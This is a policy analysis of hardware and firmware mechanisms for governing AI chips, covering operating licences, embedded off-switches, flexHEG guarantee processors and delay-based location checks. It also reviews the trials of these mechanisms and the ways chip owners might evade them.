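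CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend a lot and do not mind being discovered. A cloud company under domestic regulation probably belongs in the minimally adversarial setting, where firmware licences might be good enough. A state-backed buyer of smuggled chips is closer to the openly adversarial setting.

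Scher and Thiergart suggest that security cameras or other ways of revealing tampering could make firmware licences effective even on current chips. That could work under a treaty that gives inspectors access to data centres. It would not help with smuggled chips, because inspectors do not know where the chips are.

Ansari also groups attackers and reaches a more encouraging conclusion about physical attacks. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware and in the licence check, which signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot can address in principle. States have laboratories that can alter individual chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be economically implausible. Ansari therefore argues that safeguards can be less than perfectly tamper-proof as long as they make evasion cost more than compliance for most owners and leave evidence when a state interferes.

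An attacker who found a flaw in the firmware itself could use it on every chip with that version, and an update would fix only the chips whose owners installed it. Petrie considers attacks that spread cheaply to thousands of chips the most important to prevent. For firmware licences, such attacks are probably a greater danger than laboratory work on single chips.

The meter is also a weak point. Ansari compares three ways of measuring a chip's work and rates the existing performance counters as the cheapest and the weakest against a hostile owner. The other two, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure and many small off-switches spread across the chip, need new hardware. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and the sealed processor for treaties.

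Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the counters in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, stating that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, falsify or suppress them. Petrie's meter might resist such tampering better, since it would run in signed firmware and halt the chip from inside, without relying on the host to pass on a reading. Whether it would depends on details of the chip that NVIDIA has not published.

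*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. When the same chip does the AI work and checks it, stronger security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper also says that NVIDIA's chips have a general-purpose control processor (the GSP) but no dedicated hardware security module. That description relies on a source from 2022 and fits Ampere better than Hopper, which has a separate security processor. The paper allows that existing mechanisms may still prove secure enough.

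### Firmware that checks what a chip is doing

Petrie's licence can only permit or forbid all use of a chip. Under other proposals, firmware would examine the computations a chip runs. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes a cryptographically certified layer of firmware that checks whether a chip is following a set of rules. Several countries would agree on the rules and could change them later. A rule might limit the type or size of a computation, or require a licence.

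Petrie and Aarne examine which existing parts could run such checks. They consider the control processors on the AI chip especially promising because these can read the chip's state directly and because an attacker would struggle to interfere with signals that never leave the chip.

However, these processors may be too slow for some checks. Ideally, the checking processor could repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks on a Blackwell chip to confirm that the chip did what its owner declared. That would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The control processors are designed to manage the chip, so they could probably count operations and compare records but not repeat much of the AI work.

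Safeguards could also run on the network card. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can handle 100 gigabytes of data per second. NVIDIA could update the card's firmware to check the traffic that leaves the server. But most of a chip's traffic does not pass through the card. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with nearby chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, and about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory. A training job small enough to fit on directly connected chips might send very little through the card.

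Network cards can also read an AI chip's memory directly, which would let them inspect the model or the data. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing this, so NVIDIA would have to change the mode to allow it.

Firmware could also limit which chips work together. In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, each chip encrypts the data it sends and shares the key only with approved chips, so a chip outside the group cannot join the training run. They estimate how much computing power this would take on an H100 without special circuits. A standard method of encryption and authentication needs roughly 75 operations per byte, and the H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second. Encrypting all the traffic to nearby chips would therefore use

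(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting only its connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5 per cent. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified programs on the chip might do the encryption, but nobody has yet worked out how to get the keys to those programs safely. Blackwell already has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, so the cost would matter mainly for older chips.

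Some rules are much harder to enforce than others. Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years for firmware restrictions such as forbidding training across more than 16 chips, or permitting it only for models that an international authority has approved. Blocking backpropagation, the step in training that works out how to adjust a model, could take 2 to 15 years and may be impossible. Backpropagation uses much the same mathematics as permitted work, so the firmware would have trouble telling the two apart.

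They add that such restrictions are harder to keep secure unless they are tied to an expiring licence. An owner who finds a way around a permanent rule can leave that version of the firmware on the chip. With an expiring licence, the regulator could refuse to renew until the owner installed a corrected version.

Firmware could also keep records without restricting anything. Ansari describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory and computes its hash. Inspectors would later check the hashes from a sample of chips against the developer's account of the training run. Methods for comparing the two are still immature, but Scher and Thiergart think this kind of logging is probably worth trying on existing chips.

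The table compares the ratings for measures that firmware might deliver. Ansari rates a measure "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if nobody has a working prototype.

| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licences | Medium feasibility, 1–3 years; very unlikely to hold against states | Near-term using existing commercial security features; requires R&D to resist states |
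| Location checks by timed reply | High, 2–4 years; may not need new hardware | Near-term |
| Limits on what a chip may run | Medium, 2–5 years; could be very difficult to secure on existing hardware | Not rated |
| Records of model snapshots | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Blocking backpropagation | Low, 2–15 years | Not rated |

Location checks rate best in both columns, partly because they require less of the chip. The chip has to sign a reply with a key that the owner cannot copy, but it does not have to measure its own work or stop itself. Scher and Thiergart still doubt that current chips can protect the key from physical attack.

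### Evidence from software alone

EQTY Lab's host software signs its record of a training run in two stages. Keys built into the server's CPU and AI chip first sign a record of the software present at the start, along with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can compare them with the signatures and confirm what ran.

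Handing over full logs could reveal how a developer builds its models, so Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to automate the check. The developer could build models through an approved interface that rejects forbidden jobs, or the software could scan the code and usage data for signs of such jobs. Or the developer could make a specific claim, such as the number of operations in a training run, and the software would verify only that claim. If the job passed, the software would sign a certificate that gave the result without the details.

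The developer can still run other jobs without the software, but an auditor can partly make up for this with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. For example, a data centre with 1,000 chips can provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If signed records account for 700,000 of these, at most 20,000 remain for undeclared work, which may be too few for a forbidden training run. The auditor must know about every chip and have accurate figures for the declared work. These figures can be uncertain because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25.

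Monfared and colleagues tried to get evidence from chips without trusting the firmware, the counters or the host computer. An inspector's server sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work. On a T4, an older NVIDIA data centre chip, answers took longer when a small language model was running at the same time, and longer still with a larger one.

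One of their tests checks whether a block of random data is still in the chip's own memory. The inspector puts the data there in advance and later, at an unpredictable time, sends a puzzle that requires the chip to read it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. At the H100 speeds that Petrie and Aarne give, reading 10 gigabytes would take about 0.003 seconds from the chip's own memory and about 0.08 seconds from outside it. This test uses much less power than a constant stream of puzzles.

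A slow answer shows that something else is using the chip or its memory, but not what that is. The puzzles can identify only a chip's model, so an owner could have another chip of the same model answer. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of use and do not claim that the measurements enforce anything.

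## Designs that need new hardware

A firmware update can put a chip's existing parts to new use but cannot add any. Four protections against a well-funded owner therefore need new hardware:

- a tamper-resistant enclosure, because signed firmware does not stop anyone from opening a server and attaching probes;
- more secure memory, because an H100 may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses for recording used licences;
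- an independent checking processor, because the control processors on NVIDIA's chips are proprietary and probably too slow to repeat much of the AI work;
- controls spread through the chip's circuits, because a licence check in firmware happens in one place, and one successful attack there frees the whole chip.

Cryptography could in theory do some of this without new hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, would let a developer prove a claim about a training run without revealing anything else about it. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes such methods as still far too computationally demanding for AI.

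### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the licence check out of firmware and into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or choosing which way to send a packet of data. The blocks work independently:

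1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip cannot compute.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. A control processor on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
4. The regulator signs each nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence for that block.
5. Each block checks its licence with a public key wired into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
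6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working until it gets a new licence.

The chip stops by default because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded building. An owner cannot reuse old licences and needs new ones after every restart, as in the version of Petrie's 2024 design that used random numbers. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the regulator would sign about 3.65 × 10^13 nonces. The chance that a new nonce would match any of them is about 10^-25.

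An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas normally a single flaw is enough. If someone using a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits, could disable each block cleanly 99.9 per cent of the time but ruined the chip otherwise, they would manage to disable 5,000 blocks on about 0.7 per cent of chips, and all 10,000 on about 1 chip in 22,000.

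This calculation assumes that the blocks fail separately, but a flaw in their shared design could defeat all of them at once. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block. Some would use signatures that resist quantum computers, and others would use no cryptography, only a long secret that the regulator also holds. A stolen signing key would be harder to deal with, because no update can replace a public key that is part of the circuitry. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

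Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would account for

(10,000 × 40,000) / (80 × 10^9) = 0.005.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives a share of the transistors, not a measured area. Memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does, and the estimate leaves out the wiring that would carry nonces and licences to every block. Even if the blocks' share of the area were three times their share of the transistors, they would cover only 1.5 per cent of the chip. Fitting them into the layout without slowing the chip is probably a bigger problem than finding the space.

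Petrie says that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which seems to assume fewer blocks, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but the operator of a data centre kept offline for security may object to sending out any random-looking data, since it could hide stolen information.

### A checking processor in a sealed enclosure

The off-switch allows or blocks all use of a chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would also check what the chip is doing. It combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and applies rules, with a secure enclosure around both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, presents it as a substitute for an inspector whom rival states would all trust. The processor would have access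 to the details of a training run but release only a signed answer, such as confirmation that the run stayed below an agreed amount of computing.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path into and out of the AI chip, a position Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. From there, the processor can read, encrypt or block everything that passes, even if the AI chip's inner workings can't be trusted.

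One example is counting operations across many chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. An interlock would instead keep a separate count for every chip that had contributed to its data, and send the whole list with each message. Chip A would receive a list showing 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and add them to get 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

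A developer might try to get around a limit on operations per run by exporting a partly trained model and loading it back as new data. To prevent this, the interlock could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs with three months between each, a total wait of 27 months.

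**The enclosure.** A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which may be enough where inspectors can visit. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases the keys or destroys the chip. A fine conductive mesh runs through its walls, and breaking the mesh changes its electrical properties, which triggers the circuit that does this. The circuit could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it, which could work on existing chips. Another method is to build in thousands of antifuses, which permanently join connections when they receive a high voltage, but this requires a new chip design. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone cut the power.

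Companies have sealed small cryptographic modules this way for decades, but AI chips produce much more heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving an opening for a probe. Repairs are also a problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but it would contain more parts that could fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures.

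They found only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against tampering as an open problem. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden than many scattered circuits but is also a single point of failure.

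**Trust between rivals.** A government might suspect that another country had hidden a flaw in the design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An open design would help, because experts from each country could ask for the reason behind every choice. If that failed, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security parts from 5 per cent of the total to 10 per cent. Both blocs would also still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors.

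### Installing the hardware before agreeing on the rules

A guarantee processor's rules are part of its firmware, so chips could leave the factory with no restrictions and only the ability to prove claims that their owners choose to make. If governments later agreed to limit training runs, they could sign an update that enforced the limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this "deferral" of the rules. Deferral is useful because the hardware takes years to build and install, and nobody can say now which risks the rules will have to address.

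A flexHEG could require signatures on an update from *k* out of *n* named parties, instead of from the manufacturer alone. The processor hashes the update, counts the valid signatures from different parties on its list, and installs the update only if there are at least *k*. A small change to a numerical limit might need fewer signatures than a new set of rules. An update could also change the list of parties or the number of signatures required for later updates.

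Aarne and Petrie suggest a simple arrangement for a treaty. A small group of major states, or blocs of states, would act as approvers. Every approver would have to sign each change, so none could be bound by rules it had rejected. Each update would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a newer one would lock, so owners could not avoid new rules by never updating. If the approvers failed to agree on the next update, a majority of them could extend the current one.

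Without extensions, one approver could stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. That would be especially dangerous if the approver had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. But extensions also allow cheating. If three approvers agreed on a stricter rule, two of them could secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in their own data centres, and their chips could not detect that a newer rule existed. Attestation would reveal the old firmware on any chip that inspectors knew about, but not on chips reported as lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a secure device that refuses to sign two conflicting updates, but they leave the details to later research.

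Owners may worry about what future updates will impose. A permanent baseline could reassure them by letting chips whose updates had expired still do small jobs, perhaps in groups below a fixed size, and no later update could take that away. However, nobody could fix a flaw in the baseline without the owners' cooperation, and Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions. Updates could instead be voluntary, and owners would then install only those that gave them more freedom. That would suit a treaty that started with strict rules and relaxed them over time, but it would prevent governments from tightening the rules when they learned of a new danger.

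The hardware also limits which rules governments can add later, since an update cannot give the processor access to data that never reaches it. Some rules may not be suitable for enforcement by any chip. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip used to search software for weaknesses cannot detect whether its user plans to repair or exploit them.

### Adding a component to existing servers

Deploying a guarantee processor does not require a new AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider putting one on an expansion card, a replacement network card or a replacement management module.

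The expansion card needs a free slot. Each tray of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free. A card in one of them could read the AI chip's memory directly. But the data would pass through several other components, and a skilled owner might alter one of them to return false readings.

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising option for outside developers, but it would be an incomplete interlock because it misses the NVLink traffic between neighbouring chips. Large cloud companies have also built their own network hardware and security around these cards, and replacing that hardware and security would be expensive.

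The management module has less effect on the AI chip's speed, so operators would probably object less to changing it. It already measures power use, but an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

Adding any of these components would be faster than redesigning the chip, but an owner could divert some servers before anyone fitted the component. A processor built into the AI chip avoids this because the factory makes both together. An added component also needs an enclosure to stop the owner from unplugging it, so it would not be secure until someone designs an enclosure that fits existing servers.

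*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that relies more on people. It would use off-the-shelf parts, and guards and inspectors would confirm that the devices were installed and wired correctly. Seals and device keys would not be its only defence, but the system was still a design on paper, not yet ready for laboratory attack tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another way to collect evidence of what a group of chips has done, and leaves undeclared chips to other methods. Neither approach would help with smuggled chips.

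### Lead times, funding and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a change to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. This is consistent with reports they mention that a major change takes 3 years from design to rollout.

They also outline a project through which outsiders could develop a flexHEG for existing servers, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates of the work are:

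| Part of the project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of the chips' computations | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 14 or more |

This adds up to between 52 and 92 person-years, or somewhat more, not counting the work of combining the parts. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take 2 to 4 years if the parts are easy to integrate with current servers. If not, deployment would have to wait for the chip designers. They wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. A project started in April 2025, when they wrote, would finish between 2027 and 2029.

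Known funding is small by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in expected grants, including grants to the companies Amodo Design ($1.23 million) and TamperSec ($461,000). A later call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered $2 million to $10 million for several kinds of chip safeguards. It prioritized firmware updates and added components over new chip designs, and asked for enclosures that would fit leading NVIDIA chips. Longview expected that openly hostile states could defeat any such safeguard, so it focused on owners who would cheat only if they thought they wouldn't be caught.

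Early prototypes are modest. In August 2024, the flexHEG researchers reported work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, most of it spent on the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail. Petrie reports no test chip in the paper on the off-switch. In 2026, Ansari still rated location checks built into strongly tamper-resistant hardware as needing research, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) described full on-chip governance as unavailable on most hardware.

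### Whether to start with firmware

These delays are the main reason to start with firmware. Petrie (2024) argues that the regulator could keep the same licences and approval process when better hardware arrived. That argument holds if the new hardware performs the same check more securely.

The firmware design's licensing system would work less well for the embedded off-switch, which needs a separate signature for every block. For a data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each, the regulator would sign a billion nonces at every renewal, compared with 100,000 licences under the firmware design. Computers can sign that many, but the licence format and the signing service would have to change. The regulator could still keep its register of chips and owners, its criteria for granting licences and its procedures for protecting the keys, which probably take longer to set up than a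 new licence format.

Early use would also expose faults while the stakes were lower. Petrie and colleagues expect the first flexHEGs to rely on makeshift protection such as locks, seals and cameras. They argue that using these early versions in real data centres would show how secure and reliable the design was, and give people reason to trust it before a treaty depended on it.

If the first version is weak, officials might trust the licences too much and approve an export they would otherwise refuse. If the buyer then broke the firmware, the chips would already be abroad, and the government would be worse off than if licences had never existed. CNAS's proposal mostly avoids this by adding firmware licences only to sales that are already planned, so a broken licence would leave the government about as well off as it would have been without one. Petrie and colleagues hope that secure chips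 will eventually allow sales to more countries, so it is important for outsiders to try to break each version before anyone relaxes export rules because of it.

A working firmware system could also reduce the pressure for better hardware. A manufacturer could argue that an expensive redesign was unnecessary, and a regulator might struggle to disagree, since successful evasion leaves little evidence. Customer demand encouraged NVIDIA to improve confidential computing, but it would probably not encourage this redesign. A government could set a deadline for the new hardware when it required the firmware, and issue shorter licences to older chips after that deadline. If it waited for the firmware to fail before ordering a redesign, and the redesign took the reported 3 years, even new chips would have only the broken firmware during those years.

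## Trials of location checks on existing chips

Location checks have gone further in practice than any other safeguard proposed for export control. Researchers and NVIDIA have tested parts of them on chips already sold, mostly using ordinary software rather than new firmware.

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips in data centres. Its signals often fail to reach chips inside a building, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS also considers methods based on internet addresses or nearby phone masts too easy to deceive. It recommends delay-based location verification, which times a signed reply from the chip. The resulting location is much less precise than with GPS, but the speed of light limits how far an owner can falsify it.

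### From a reply time to a distance

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose that a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place, gets a reply *R* milliseconds after it sends a signal. The signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

200 × *R*/2 = 100*R* kilometres.

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. A full check goes roughly like this:

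1. The landmark sends a new random number to the server that contains the chip, and starts a timer.
2. The server's CPU passes the number to the AI chip. The chip signs it with its device key, and the CPU sends the signed number back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion on the network can only lengthen the trip.
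5. It draws a circle with the resulting radius. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

The CPU has to take part because most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection themselves. The CPU must only relay the chip's messages and never hold a copy of the key, as an unsigned design document also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes. The owner also has to open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks. The time the chip spends signing counts towards the measured time, so a delay of 5 ms inside the server adds 500 km to the radius.

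IAPS gives an example using real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach the landmark, which puts the chip within 933 km of it and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. The true distance is about 1,400 km, but internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. The Shanghai result means only that the check has failed to clear the chip and that someone should investigate. It does not prove that the chip is in China, because the 4,848 km circle also contains all of Japan.

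It is harder to show that a chip is not in China or Russia when the chip is supposed to be near one of them, because it must reply to a landmark faster. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,000 km from China, so a round trip of 10 ms to a landmark in the city could show that a local chip is not in China. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1 ms.

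### What the owner can and cannot fake

An owner who controls the server and its network connection can delay every reply. A delay of 20 ms adds 2,000 km to the radius within which the chip could be. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because the chip cannot sign the random number before it arrives and no signal can travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is very weak evidence of its location.

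For this reason, IAPS suggests a hard limit on reply time, after which the regulator would treat the chip's location as unconfirmed. Adding delay would then only draw attention to the owner. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly notes that added delay could expand the chip's possible area to the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious.

This protection weakens if distances are calculated using a signal speed below the physical limit. In the unsigned design, landmarks first time signals among themselves. A curve set above about 95 per cent of those measurements then converts times into distances. It gives smaller circles than the physical limit would because it allows for the usual detours and congestion. But an owner with a private fibre line avoids those detours, so the chip could appear closer than it is. IAPS very roughly estimates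 the rent for such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk at $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling operation could afford.

If the check assumes a maximum signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, a private fibre line could not produce a false location. A radio or laser link still could, because signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Using that higher speed instead would increase the radius of each circle by half. The Tokyo chip's radius would become 1,400 km, which reaches the Chinese coast, so an honest owner would fail the check. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS thought the stricter rule might fail to clear legitimate chips more than half the time.

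Owners have more room to cheat if the system estimates a single most likely location, because they can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks and not others. IAPS cites attacks that moved an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Export control only requires proof that a chip is outside certain countries, so the simple circles are probably the better choice.

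### A stolen device key

The timing shows where the reply came from, and the signature shows which key signed it. Together they locate the chip only if the key is still inside it. An owner who extracted the key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur and ship the chip to China. The computer would answer a nearby landmark with a valid signature within a millisecond or two, for as long as the owner kept it running.

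The same trick fails without the key. The computer in Kuala Lumpur would have to forward each random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature, and the landmark would detect the delay.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as laboratory tools that might extract a key. However, Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove from the chip. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to extract 2,400 keys without ruining the chips.

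### The demonstration on H100s

Someone has run a delay-based check on H100s, but few details are public. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the demonstration successful and says the landmarks were servers rented through Google Cloud Run. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill of that name, also mentions working prototypes on H100s and gives an accuracy of about 50 miles for the method in general. Neither account reports the number of chips, the distances, the error, or any attempt to cheat the check.

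The demonstration probably needed only software on the host computer. The H100 can already sign a random number as part of attestation, and the method Transformer describes relies on that ability. An outside group also could not have changed the firmware without NVIDIA's signature.

The demonstration is useful evidence that the parts work together, with an H100 identifying itself to a rented server and the server timing the reply. It provides little evidence about how often a global system would wrongly fail honest owners. Some cloud companies also route traffic over private networks that add delay, which makes their rented servers less suitable for this purpose.

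IAPS and AI Frontiers both expected a location check to arrive as a firmware update. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, did not think the update would be much work for NVIDIA. If host software alone can run the check, the main reason to change the firmware would be to make the check compulsory.

### Locating rented chips with public probes

The most detailed numbers come from a June 2026 trial on rented machines. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested whether a customer could check a cloud company's claims about a chip without the company's help or a key from NVIDIA. The trial used only software that any customer can run and changed no firmware.

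The location trials relied on public landmarks, which are computers at known locations. An early test timed signals from a rented machine in Sofia to these landmarks. Two later tests used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at published locations. Devices around the world timed their connections to the machine, and each timing set a maximum distance, which defined a circle around the device that had to contain the machine. The researchers then checked whether the circles excluded a list of decoy cities.

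| Rented machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Excluded New York, Mumbai and seven other cities, but not Reykjavik |
| V100 server | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 decoys excluded |
| B200 server | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 decoys excluded |

The V100 and B200 tests used almost the same number of landmarks, but the B200 result was several times more precise because one landmark happened to be much closer to the chip. That landmark got its reply in 0.79 ms. A few landmarks near the main data centres may therefore be more useful than hundreds spread evenly around the world.

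The B200 test also showed that a regulator cannot rely on a public landmark's stated position. One of the 169 landmarks that responded reported a reply in under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it was inconsistent with the others. A regulator would want to run its own landmarks, or at least confirm the locations of public ones.

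A more serious limitation is that the landmarks timed the server's ordinary network connection, not a signed reply from the AI chip. Alpay and Alpay identified the chip separately, by measuring its physical traits, and combined the two results in one certificate. They argue that the physical measurement prevents an owner from answering with a different machine, but a dishonest owner might answer the timed signals from a server at the claimed site and use a chip elsewhere for the slower physical measurements. The trial did not test this, and the companies that rented out the machines had no particular reason to try it.

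### NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA, which can reach far more customers than any research group, has also built a location check. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately in recent months but had not released it. Customers could choose to install it as a software update. It would use the chips' confidential computing features and measure how long they take to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official compared its precision to that of other internet-based location services. The check would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation, while NVIDIA studied options for Hopper and Ampere.

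NVIDIA presented the product mainly as a way for data centre operators to monitor temperature, power use and faults. It said the product was optional and could only read data, not change how a chip works. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the product was generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer uses the usual Linux tools to install a program on the host computer, which sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service.

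It is unclear whether the released product includes the location check. NVIDIA's launch post describes inventory, health alerts and a daily check of each chip's firmware, but does not mention timing replies. Release notes for version 1.9 of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* mention location fields for machines and for "compute zones" (groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same site), but do not explain how the service fills in those fields. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took the zones to mean that the software can detect where chips are, but the location could be whatever the customer entered.

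Support for older chips is also limited. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the last two. NVIDIA does not list Ampere as supported. The H100, a Hopper chip, can produce attestation reports, so the limitation is probably in NVIDIA's service rather than the chip. Until NVIDIA adds attestation for Hopper, the service has no signed evidence of which Hopper chip it is monitoring and has to rely on host software, which the owner controls.

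Smugglers would not install a location check in this form, so even a complete one would mostly help owners who want to prove where their chips are, for instance to reassure a supplier.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

To deal with stolen keys, Tee and Happel identify a chip by small physical differences from manufacturing, which an owner cannot copy onto another machine. They tested this on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. The method needs only a program on the host, not new firmware.

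The program makes the chip's computing blocks race to increase a shared counter by one. Each block records the number it finds, which shows its place in the order. Slight differences between chips change the order, and the full list of these numbers forms the fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, determines which parts of each block take part and how long they wait. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot answer a new challenge with an old result.

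Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They stored eight of every ten runs as references and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

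Other work supports the idea that chips of the same model differ enough to tell apart. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40s by how long each block took to reach a shared part of the chip's memory. The average times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the blocks differed so much that a simple classifier always separated the chips. Alpay and Alpay found that a similar pattern barely changed during six hours of full load on one RTX 5090, a consumer chip. Nobody has shown that fingerprints stay stable over years of use, or after a chip is shipped to another country.

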